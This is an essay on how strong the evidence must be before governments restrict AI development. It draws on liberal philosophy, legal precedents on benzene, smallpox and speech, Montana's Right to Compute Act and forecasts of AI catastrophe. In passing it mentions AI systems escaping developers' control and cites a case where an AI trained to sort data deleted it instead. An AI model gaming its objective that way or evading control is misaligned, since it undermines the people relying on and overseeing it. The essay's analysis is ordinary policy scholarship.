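The reply works for property and traffic, where almost everyone prefers some rule to none, but AI is a harder case. Suppose one citizen fears extinction and ranks a ban on large training runs first, then licensing, then a duty to report incidents, and no law last. Another thinks AI is an ordinary technology and would accept the reporting duty, but would rather have no law than licensing or a ban. The reporting duty is the only option both prefer to no law. If both views are reasonable, Gaus's method answers Tokson's objection for most existing law but still excludes the stronger restrictions on AI.

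The result depends on treating "no law" as the default. Lister would apply public justification to the reasons behind a decision rather than to the law itself. On this approach, a legislature must leave out reasons that some citizens could not accept as reasons, such as the teaching of one church, but it may act on shared values even when reasonable people disagree about how to apply them. Everyone has a reason to want to stay alive, so a pause intended to prevent mass death would be eligible. The philosopher James Boettcher also criticises the strong presumption against state coercion, under which a reason that only one qualified citizen recognises may block a law.

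Lister's version seems better suited to AI. Liberals developed the idea of public justification largely in response to religious conflict, where no evidence could settle the dispute, but evidence may eventually help to show whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely. However, Lister's version allows a state to act on any plausible argument from shared values, so it offers much weaker support for the clarity requirement.

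Reasonable people also reject the principle of public justification itself, so it may fail its own test. Some defenders argue that their version passes, and others that a principle about laws need not apply to itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can dispute the moral importance of justification, but they add a practical argument based on the opposition to an AI safety bill in California. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, while others were scholars and advocates of progress. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons. A restriction that lacks a clear public case may therefore be hard to pass or keep, even if it is legitimate.

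### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

The second argument does not depend on what reasonable people can accept. When a ban on releasing a type of AI model takes effect, developers lose their projects and users lose a tool. The benefit comes only if the hazard is real and the ban reduces it.

However, this difference is not enough to justify a demand for clarity. People accept the certain cost of a premium to insure against fires that will probably never happen. Suppose a rule is certain to cost $10 billion and has a one in 10 chance of averting a $200 billion loss. The expected benefit is $20 billion, so the rule is worth having even though it will probably achieve nothing.

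The argument becomes stronger if the rule could also backfire. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance that it causes a $200 billion loss, perhaps because it moves the work to less careful developers. The expected benefit and the expected harm then cancel out, leaving a net loss of $10 billion. The rule breaks even when the chance of backfiring is 5%. Officials can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about how much a restriction will help, but much less about whether it will help or harm.

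Huemer, who used a lifeboat example to justify coercion in a plain emergency, is more pessimistic. *In Praise of Passivity* (Huemer, 2012) argues that voters, activists and leaders often lack basic facts, and that even experts can predict little about the results of policy. A policy made in extreme ignorance is therefore much more likely to do harm than good. He suggests that nobody should impose a restriction by force unless experts essentially agree on its value after free debate. He also concludes that intervention needs stronger proof than non-intervention, because governments are responsible for the harm they do in a way they are not for the harm they leave alone. For example, he holds them responsible for the damage their drug laws do, but not for the damage drug users would do to themselves without those laws.

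The comparison with drugs fits AI poorly, because drug users in this example harm themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who had no part in building the system. A government that could have protected those people would have less excuse for failing to do so. Huemer's demand for expert agreement would also rule out any major restriction on AI while experts remain divided, which could be until the harm occurs.

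Uncertainty is also a problem for people who are confident that restrictions are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay on forecasts by predicting that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader reasonably asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's own *AI as Normal Technology* describes the consequences of AI policies as uncertain in direction as well as size. This uncertainty supports the view that a ban's benefits are unclear, but the view that a ban would probably do harm needs its own evidence. Unclear benefits are enough to defeat a ban under a presumption of liberty, but without that presumption they leave the question open.

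Another reader pointed out that both sides need to know what would happen without a restriction to judge how much it helps. This is simple for an asteroid, which will stay on course unless somebody decides to deflect it. But AI companies already try to make their systems reliable and controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. The share of the risk that a law removes, *r*, therefore depends on how much safety work the companies would have done anyway.

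### How a low standard invites abuse

The third argument is that officials could abuse the power. Mill, in *On Liberty*, accepts that governments should try to prevent crime as well as punish it, but he thinks the power to prevent is "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish. Almost anything a person may legitimately do also makes some crime easier. A kitchen knife makes stabbing easier, and a chemistry lesson could help someone make a bomb. If officials only had to point to such a connection, they could ban nearly anything without lying.

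Kapoor and Narayanan give two American examples in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. In the second example, the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

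In both cases the hazard was real, since bombers can read instructions and criminals can encrypt their messages. The problem was the remedy, which would have burdened many innocent people. But we can't tell from two examples, chosen by critics of restriction, how often early restrictions turn out badly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention that Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after a wave of terrorist attacks with dynamite.

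They also fear that demands for control will keep growing. Because AI techniques spread quickly, a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands may begin by controlling chips and end by deciding which research people can publish. They therefore ask supporters of strong measures where they would stop. This is a reasonable question, and supporters who can answer it have a better case. A clear standard of evidence also helps, because it gives courts and voters something to check. It cannot prevent every abuse, because officials may misuse even a power that the evidence justified granting them.

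### Does the default survive when mistakes are permanent?

All three arguments are easiest to accept when people can wait for better evidence and correct their mistakes. Tokson worries that caution about regulating will delay restrictions "until it is far too late", and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it may be too late to act by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears.

A standard of proof is a choice about which mistakes to risk. Let *C* be the loss if the state imposes a restriction that makes no difference, and *L* the net loss if it fails to impose one that would have prevented the harm. The chance that the restriction makes the difference is *p* × *r*. If it never backfires, it is worth imposing when

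*p* × *r* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If imposing a needless restriction is as bad as failing to impose a needed one, the restriction must be more likely than not to prevent the harm. If failing to act is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. Requiring certainty, or even a better-than-even chance, is therefore too strict when the harm would be catastrophic.

The formula handles tiny chances of extinction as badly as Feinberg's rule does, because the required probability falls towards zero as *L* grows. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. High stakes can greatly lower the standard, but supporters should still have to explain how the restriction would work and give evidence, open to criticism, that it would lower the risk rather than raise it. Tokson's preferred rule, to choose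 the policy with the best worst case, needs the same requirement, because a restriction can have a terrible worst case too.

Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that controls on AI might permanently expand government power. Still, governments did withdraw the controls on encryption, while nobody could reverse an extinction. This difference favours acting early, provided the restriction really is temporary.

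A deeper objection is that having no law may not leave people free. Republican political theorists such as Philip Pettit define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, so people lose freedom when somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with freedom as non-interference. On the republican view, a company that could endanger everyone at its own discretion would make everyone less free, and so would a regulator that could refuse licences on a whim. One contributor to Liberty Matters (2018), an online discussion forum, doubts that liberty is the default in any society and thinks only particular liberties have strong presumptions in their favour. If so, the presumption is probably stronger for the freedom to publish research than for the freedom to run an unlimited number of chips.

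The default therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. People who want a restriction must still make their case first, and doubt about whether the restriction would help or harm counts against them. But they do not have to prove that the hazard is real, and the more permanent the possible harm, the less certainty anyone can fairly demand of them.

### A bar that rises with the intervention

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a more flexible standard than their 2024 principle. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers call for "extraordinary" government action. They argue that some measures are more extraordinary than others, and name three factors that make them so. The more of these factors a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

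The reduction in risk must be clearer when a rule is precautionary, because such a rule limits people without clear evidence that the anticipated harm will happen, or will happen in the expected way. It must be clearer still if a less restrictive alternative would also deal with the risk. The alternative usually proposed is resilience, such as helping hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their software.

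A measure also needs a stronger case if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack, the criminal is responsible, but a rule against releasing the model restricts the company and all its law-abiding users. The essay deals mainly with this kind of misuse. This second factor counts for less against restrictions meant to prevent a company from losing control of its own system, because the company would be directly responsible for the harm and would have a much weaker objection.

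The remaining factor is whether a government bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration or executive order. A government that does this loses a chance to discover that its evidence is weak, because legislatures question witnesses and hear from opponents. It also avoids the democratic accountability that makes restrictions easier for their opponents to accept. These concerns apply even though bypassing the legislature does not in itself make a rule less effective.

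On this scale, Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary commitments to evaluate models before release near the bottom, and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. Licensing and limits on open-weight models are much higher. But all three factors describe the intervention and none describes the size of the harm, so a rule to prevent spam and a rule to prevent extinction could score the same. Feinberg's rule weighs the harm but not the restriction, so someone judging a restriction needs both the scale and Feinberg's rule.

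### Incident reporting and a ban on open-weight models

Two measures near opposite ends of the scale show how it works. The first requires companies to report serious incidents involving their AI systems. The second bans open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

| Factor | Compulsory incident reporting | Ban on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Is it precautionary? | Slightly: the duty applies only after something has gone wrong | Strongly: it stops a release before anyone has misused the model |
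| Does it burden people not directly responsible? | A little: a company must file a report even if a user was at fault | Heavily: it restricts developers, researchers and ordinary users because of what a few criminals might do |
| Does it bypass normal lawmaking? | Only if the government imposes it by decree | Only if the government imposes it by decree |

The last row is the same for both because that factor depends on how a government acts, not on what it requires. A ban that a legislature debated for a year would need less justification than the same ban imposed overnight under emergency powers, but still more than a reporting duty.

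*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists reporting requirements among the policies that would help however AI develops. Reports do not make a system safer by themselves, so the reduction in risk is indirect and probably modest. A plausible account of how regulators and other companies would learn from the reports should be enough to justify requiring them, since reporting leaves people free to build and use what they like. Supporters of a ban on open-weight models would need much stronger evidence. They would have to show that these models add substantially to what criminals can already do with other tools, and that the ban would keep the models away from criminals. A ban in one country would leave foreign models available for download.

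Mill reached a similar conclusion about poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he thought, the state could rightly prohibit it. But poisons also have useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. He also rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make poison expensive for legitimate buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. These measures would barely inconvenience honest buyers but would make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection.

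Mill's register works because the police can still catch a poisoner after the murder, and the prospect of being caught deters others. It would be little use against a harm so large that no police were left to investigate. Reporting can reveal a pattern of small failures before a large one, but it too offers little protection if the first serious incident is the catastrophe. Open-weight models make this problem worse, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. If there were good evidence that a particular model could help someone cause mass death, a government could reasonably block its release without waiting for the first attack. That would still not justify a ban on all open-weight models, most of which would lack that capability.

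## What standard of clarity do courts and public health authorities apply?

Judges and health officials have not agreed on how good the evidence must be before a government may restrict people in response to hazards as different as smallpox, industrial chemicals and revolution. American judges have required proof of a significant risk in one case and little more than common belief in another, depending mainly on what the legislature had authorised and which freedom was at stake.

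### Benzene and significant risk

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one. Studies had shown that benzene, which is found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or less was thin. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, found only one study that pointed to leukaemia at that level. In that study, Dow Chemical counted three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with a normal number of about 0.2. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three workers had probably been exposed to other suspect chemicals, and no workers exposed to much more benzene had died of leukaemia.

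OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless proven otherwise, then set the lowest limit that industry could meet and still survive. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Stevens reasoned that Congress wanted workplaces to be safe, which did not mean free of all risk. He noted that few people call driving unsafe, though it carries some risk. OSHA therefore had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk.

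That better-than-even standard applies to the claim that the risk is significant, not to the harm itself, which can be much less likely. Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. He left OSHA to draw a line between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

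An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is up to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA lost because it made no finding about the size of the risk. It might have won by accepting its opponents' upper estimate and arguing that a risk of that size was too high. It later estimated the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987.

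The decision left OSHA more room than the result suggests. Stevens did not require "anything approaching scientific certainty", and he allowed cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA could also require monitoring and medical tests below the limit, and tighten the limit if the results justified it. Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that workers would bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The objection is serious when a disease takes years to appear, because the best evidence comes from people who are already ill.

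Only three of the nine justices signed the passage containing the burden of proof and the numbers. Lewis Powell, who joined most of the rest, wanted OSHA to find both that the existing limit left a significant risk and that a lower limit would significantly reduce it. The second of these findings is very close to the clarity requirement. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor applied a similar test to cottonseed mills. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts agreed that the dust in these mills was more than a nuisance, but the Secretary found too little evidence that it posed a significant risk which a lower limit would substantially reduce.

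Stevens did not decide whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, in a case about dust in cotton textile mills, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to. Once OSHA had found a significant risk, it could demand whatever protection was feasible. American workplace law therefore has a version of the clarity requirement but no net benefit requirement.

### Precaution in the European courts

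European judges have applied a lower standard. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers were adding to animal feed to speed up growth, including Pfizer's virginiamycin. The Council feared that resistance would develop in the animals' bacteria, spread to bacteria in people, and stop related human medicines from working. Experiments suggested that this could happen, but nobody had proved that it had harmed a patient. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

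The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that governments may act before there is conclusive proof that a risk is real or serious, provided the data available at the time adequately back up the risk. They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. The Council could depart from its advisers' opinion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, because scientists assess a risk but political institutions decide how much of it to accept. The court also considered whether the ban was proportionate, and noted that farmers had other ways to raise animals.

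OSHA's benzene limit would probably have passed this test. Benzene certainly caused leukaemia at high doses, and reputable scientists thought low doses might cause it too.

Two months after *Pfizer*, the same court ruled against the regulator in *Artegodan v Commission*. After a review in 1996, the European Commission had let amphetamine-like slimming drugs stay on the market with new warnings and limits, but in 2000 it ordered them withdrawn. The data had hardly changed in between, but experts now wanted evidence of long-term weight loss before accepting that a slimming drug worked. The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that puts health before economic interests. But it held that withdrawing an approved medicine required new evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that cast real doubt on its safety or effectiveness. It also held that the Commission had lacked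 the power to act at all. The EU's highest court upheld the result in 2003 on that ground alone, so the passage about evidence carries less authority than *Pfizer* does.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is also a general principle of international law, and that it obliges states to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Their argument rests partly on general agreement that the risk is not zero. That agreement would not satisfy the court in *Pfizer*, because almost any conjecture has some chance of being true. Under that ruling, the case for restricting AI would depend on technical evidence about how a catastrophe could happen.

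### Smallpox and the public health conditions

Courts have usually been more deferential about infectious disease. In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said a childhood vaccination had made him ill, refused, and a court fined him $5. He offered to prove that vaccination was useless or dangerous. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the fine 7–2. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a legislature could choose between competing medical theories, and that most doctors and most of the public believed in vaccination. He said judges should intervene only if a measure had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violated people's rights. He added that courts could protect someone whose health made vaccination dangerous.

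This is a much lower standard than the one in the benzene case. It led to a good result for smallpox because the belief in vaccination was correct. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), however, the Court relied on *Jacobson* to approve the forced sterilisation of Carrie Buck, a young woman in Virginia whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. The supposed hazard was that she would have children like herself. Many educated people believed this, but the evidence for it was worthless, and the Court did not examine it closely.

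Public health ethicists have since proposed stricter conditions, though these are not law. The 2002 framework by Childress and colleagues has five. Two of them, effectiveness and proportionality, resemble the two parts of the test, and the others are necessity, least infringement and public justification. Necessity means that officials may not coerce people if a milder policy would work. For example, they should offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment before considering detention, and anyone who favours detention has to give reasons for thinking it necessary. Least infringement applies to how officials carry out the policy they have chosen. If they must reveal a patient's diagnosis, they should reveal only what is needed, and only to the people who need it. Public justification requires officials to explain their decision to those affected, which is a weaker demand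 than the philosophical principle of the same name.

### May a government coerce after neglecting milder measures?

The necessity condition is hard to apply when officials have only harsh options left through their own fault. Maxwell Smith (2024), in *Cause for coercion*, discusses New York City's tuberculosis epidemic of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The city had disregarded expert advice in order to save money and had failed to act as cases rose. It later detained some patients and required others to take their medicine under supervision.

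Smith argues that such neglect is blameworthy but does not rule out coercion. He imagines a hospital that could have improved its ventilation and screened its visitors but did neither. Late in an epidemic, restricting visits may be the only measure that still works. Forbidding the restriction because the managers failed earlier would harm patients who had no part in those failures. Governments that helped cause a danger may even have a stronger duty to protect people from it.

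Smith considers an objection that Daniel Schwartz developed for self-defence. If someone deliberately destroys their own escape route and then has to kill an attacker to survive, the killing was not truly necessary, because a less harmful option existed earlier. A government that skipped milder measures is in a similar position. But Schwartz does not think the defender has to accept death, and Smith thinks the government may still act, as long as people hold it to account for the earlier failure. Smith also thinks Upshur's version of the rule, which requires that milder methods have already been tried and failed, is too strict in a crisis because people could die during the delay.

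The argument works well for the people at risk but is less satisfying for the people coerced, who may be just as blameless. Suppose a city saves money by cutting its clinics, and a patient loses months of freedom as a result. Nozick's principle of compensation would probably give that patient a claim, and having to pay such claims might discourage neglect.

Smith also points out that people who object to coercion should be the strongest supporters of early, mild measures that make it unnecessary. By the same reasoning, opponents of an AI pause have reason to support incident reporting now, because a government that knows little about the systems it worries about may later have no effective option except a ban.

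### Discounting an evil by its improbability

American speech law is the clearest example of judges using expected harm as a legal standard and then moving away from it. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors presented evidence of what the party taught and how it was organised, but did not charge the leaders with attempting a revolution. In upholding the convictions, the appeals judge Learned Hand asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. Hand had used similar arithmetic in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, where he called an owner negligent if a precaution would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

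In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's formula. He thought the government did not have to wait until a revolution was about to begin. A court can use past accidents to estimate the risk from barges, but Vinson had no such record for a communist revolution in the United States. The formula also sets no minimum probability, so it has the same problem as Feinberg's rule when the chance of harm is tiny but the harm would be enormous. In dissent, William Douglas complained that the Court had no evidence that these communists were a real threat.

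The Court soon retreated. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), it required prosecutors to show that defendants had urged people to act, not merely to hold a belief. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally and held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

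The short *Brandenburg* opinion does not overrule *Dennis* and hardly explains the change. The best explanation is probably one Justice Louis Brandeis gave in 1927. He reasoned that people should answer a harmful argument if there is time, and that only an emergency justifies silencing the speaker. Requiring imminence also spares judges from estimating the chance of a distant revolution, as they did in 1951 at the height of the Cold War.

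Requiring harm to be imminent makes sense when the state can still prevent it at the last moment, as police can when a speaker urges a crowd towards a building. The same requirement would make quarantine useless, because officials have to act before an infected person is about to expose someone else. It is equally unsuitable for AI hazards that might arrive without warning or be impossible to reverse. It is more relevant to bans on publishing AI research, because those restrict speech directly.

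### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act*, passed in April 2025, was the first state law to set a strict standard for restrictions on computing. It requires restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights. The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres.

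The list does not mention catastrophic AI, but it is not exhaustive, and the Act's preamble acknowledges that industry leaders think some uses of powerful computing may endanger the public. A state that wanted to cap computing power could easily argue that preventing mass death is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that the cap is "demonstrably necessary", which seems to require more than the scientific support that satisfied the court in *Pfizer*. The Act does not explicitly require benefits to exceed costs, so it is stricter about clarity and necessity than about net benefit.

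The Act binds only state and local government and does not override federal law. A later legislature could amend it. However, the Act traces the right to the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution, and a court might take that as a reason to protect the right even if the Act were amended. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final version requires only that whoever deploys such a system write a reasonable risk management policy after deployment.

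Barkley and Chinault defend laws of this kind in *Right to compute explained*, written for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology. They want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They object to licences tied to computing thresholds because universities and start-ups might need permission to train advanced models. They oppose even a threshold that covers only the largest developers, arguing that it would make lower thresholds easier to impose later. Rules against harmful conduct work well for fraud but, like Mill's poison register, offer little protection if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

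Montana still appears to be the only state with a right-to-compute law. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them modelled on a bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* records that legislators sent the state's other proposal for further study. An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of that state's bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

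So far, the disputes in Montana have been about land, water and electricity. Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*, reports that after a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of Yellowstone County's voters to approve any such centre. The chair of the county commission said of the commission's legal position, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

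In October 2026 the city of Missoula broadened its definition of a data centre to close what its staff called a loophole (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on 4 November. It argues that the city has no compelling interest in stopping the company's expansion and that a blanket rule is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). There appears to be no ruling yet, but if the judge reaches the merits, the decision could be the first guide to how much evidence "demonstrably" requires, although noise from a data centre is far easier to measure than the chance of losing control of an AI system.

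## Can evidence about AI meet the clarity requirement?

Several things would have to go wrong before an AI system killed people on a huge scale. Nobody can measure the chance of the whole sequence, but researchers can test some of its parts.

### From a capable model to a catastrophe

The claim that a restriction lowers catastrophic risk from AI depends on four conditions. An AI system must have a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks. Its developers must then lose control of it, or somebody must misuse it. The loss of control or misuse must lead to a catastrophe rather than a contained incident. Finally, the restriction must interrupt this sequence at some point.

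The chance of the harm if the state does nothing, *p*, is the probability of capability, times the probability of failure given capability, times the probability of catastrophe given failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have a 50% chance of building a system capable of catastrophic harm, that such a system has a 20% chance of escaping control or being misused, and that an escape or misuse has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. A safety rule that halves the chance of escape or misuse halves the risk, so *r*, the share of the risk it removes, is 0.5.

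A restriction has to break only one link, so its supporters do not have to win every argument about the other links. But evidence about capability, failure and catastrophe bears on *p* rather than *r*, so it cannot meet the clarity requirement by itself.

### Why extinction forecasts are weak evidence

A shortcut would be to ask experts for the probability of the whole sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic works for forecasts of extinction.

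Most forecasters rely on past cases. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely developers are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

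A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI, by contrast, depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can still point to a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record cannot show whether someone overstates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event they predict, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first reports every probability honestly. The second does the same, except that it never reports less than 1%, so it gives a one in a million event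 a 1% chance.

The two forecasters differ on only about one forecast in 100, and by less than one percentage point when they do. The logarithmic scoring rule penalises forecasters more heavily the less likely they thought the actual outcome was. Under this rule, the honest forecaster's average advantage is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per forecast, while luck moves an individual score by about 0.3. Averaging over *N* forecasts shrinks the effect of luck to 0.3/√*N*, which falls well below 0.0001 only when *N* is around a hundred million. With the Brier score, another common rule, *N* must be around a trillion.

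These enormous numbers depend on a set-up in which the two forecasters predict different events, nearly all of them irrelevant to rare risks. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 1,000 shared questions on events with true probabilities below 1% would then give the honest forecaster a 95% chance of being ahead. Gross exaggeration would take fewer questions to detect. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, the forecasts would look too high, because correct 1% forecasts produce that result only about 5% of the time.

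So we can identify people who overstate the probability of rare events in general. The lack of a reference class is the stronger objection, because nobody can collect 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and a good record of forecasting floods and coups may not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. An extreme case of such selection appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may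 explain part of the gap.

### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

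The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the following 18 months and also found that AI experts did better than superforecasters, who were furthest behind along with the general public.

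Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who used such estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. The superforecasters did worse on capability, which weakens that advice but does not show that the experts are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

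Newer forecasts ask about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That is a broader category than extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' figures for an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts them with a 25% estimate of extinction within decades from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute also asked its panel how the risk would depend on the speed of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, were:

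| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI models now make forecasts too, and according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions such as who will win an election. The institute has a dashboard on which several models estimate catastrophic risks every week. Using models makes forecasts cheaper and more frequent, but models, like human forecasters, have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

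### Two defences of estimating the risk

Tokson replies that extinction looks unprecedented only if people treat it as a single event. He divides it into the development of AI more capable than humans, a failure to align that AI with human goals, and the extinction of a displaced species. Each component has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each component, then multiply the probabilities.

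Tokson does not supply his own estimates, and the answer depends heavily on them. Suppose reasonable people put the chance of highly capable AI between 20% and 90%, the chance that it is misaligned between 5% and 50%, and the chance that this causes extinction between 1% and 50%. The product then ranges from 0.01% to 22.5%, a difference of more than 2,000 to one. The precedents for extinction are also selective, because a list of species that died out does not show how many displaced species survived. The method is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose final estimates differ a hundredfold may agree about capability and differ only about what a misaligned system could do.

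Tokson also relies on a survey in which he says most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Whether a majority gave that answer depends on how the question was worded. For one 2023 wording, the median was 5%, so at least half of the researchers who answered gave 5% or less.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and earlier for the Forecasting Research Institute, defends using forecasts in policy. She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, but in words such as "unlikely", which readers interpret in very different ways. Numbers cause misunderstandings too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

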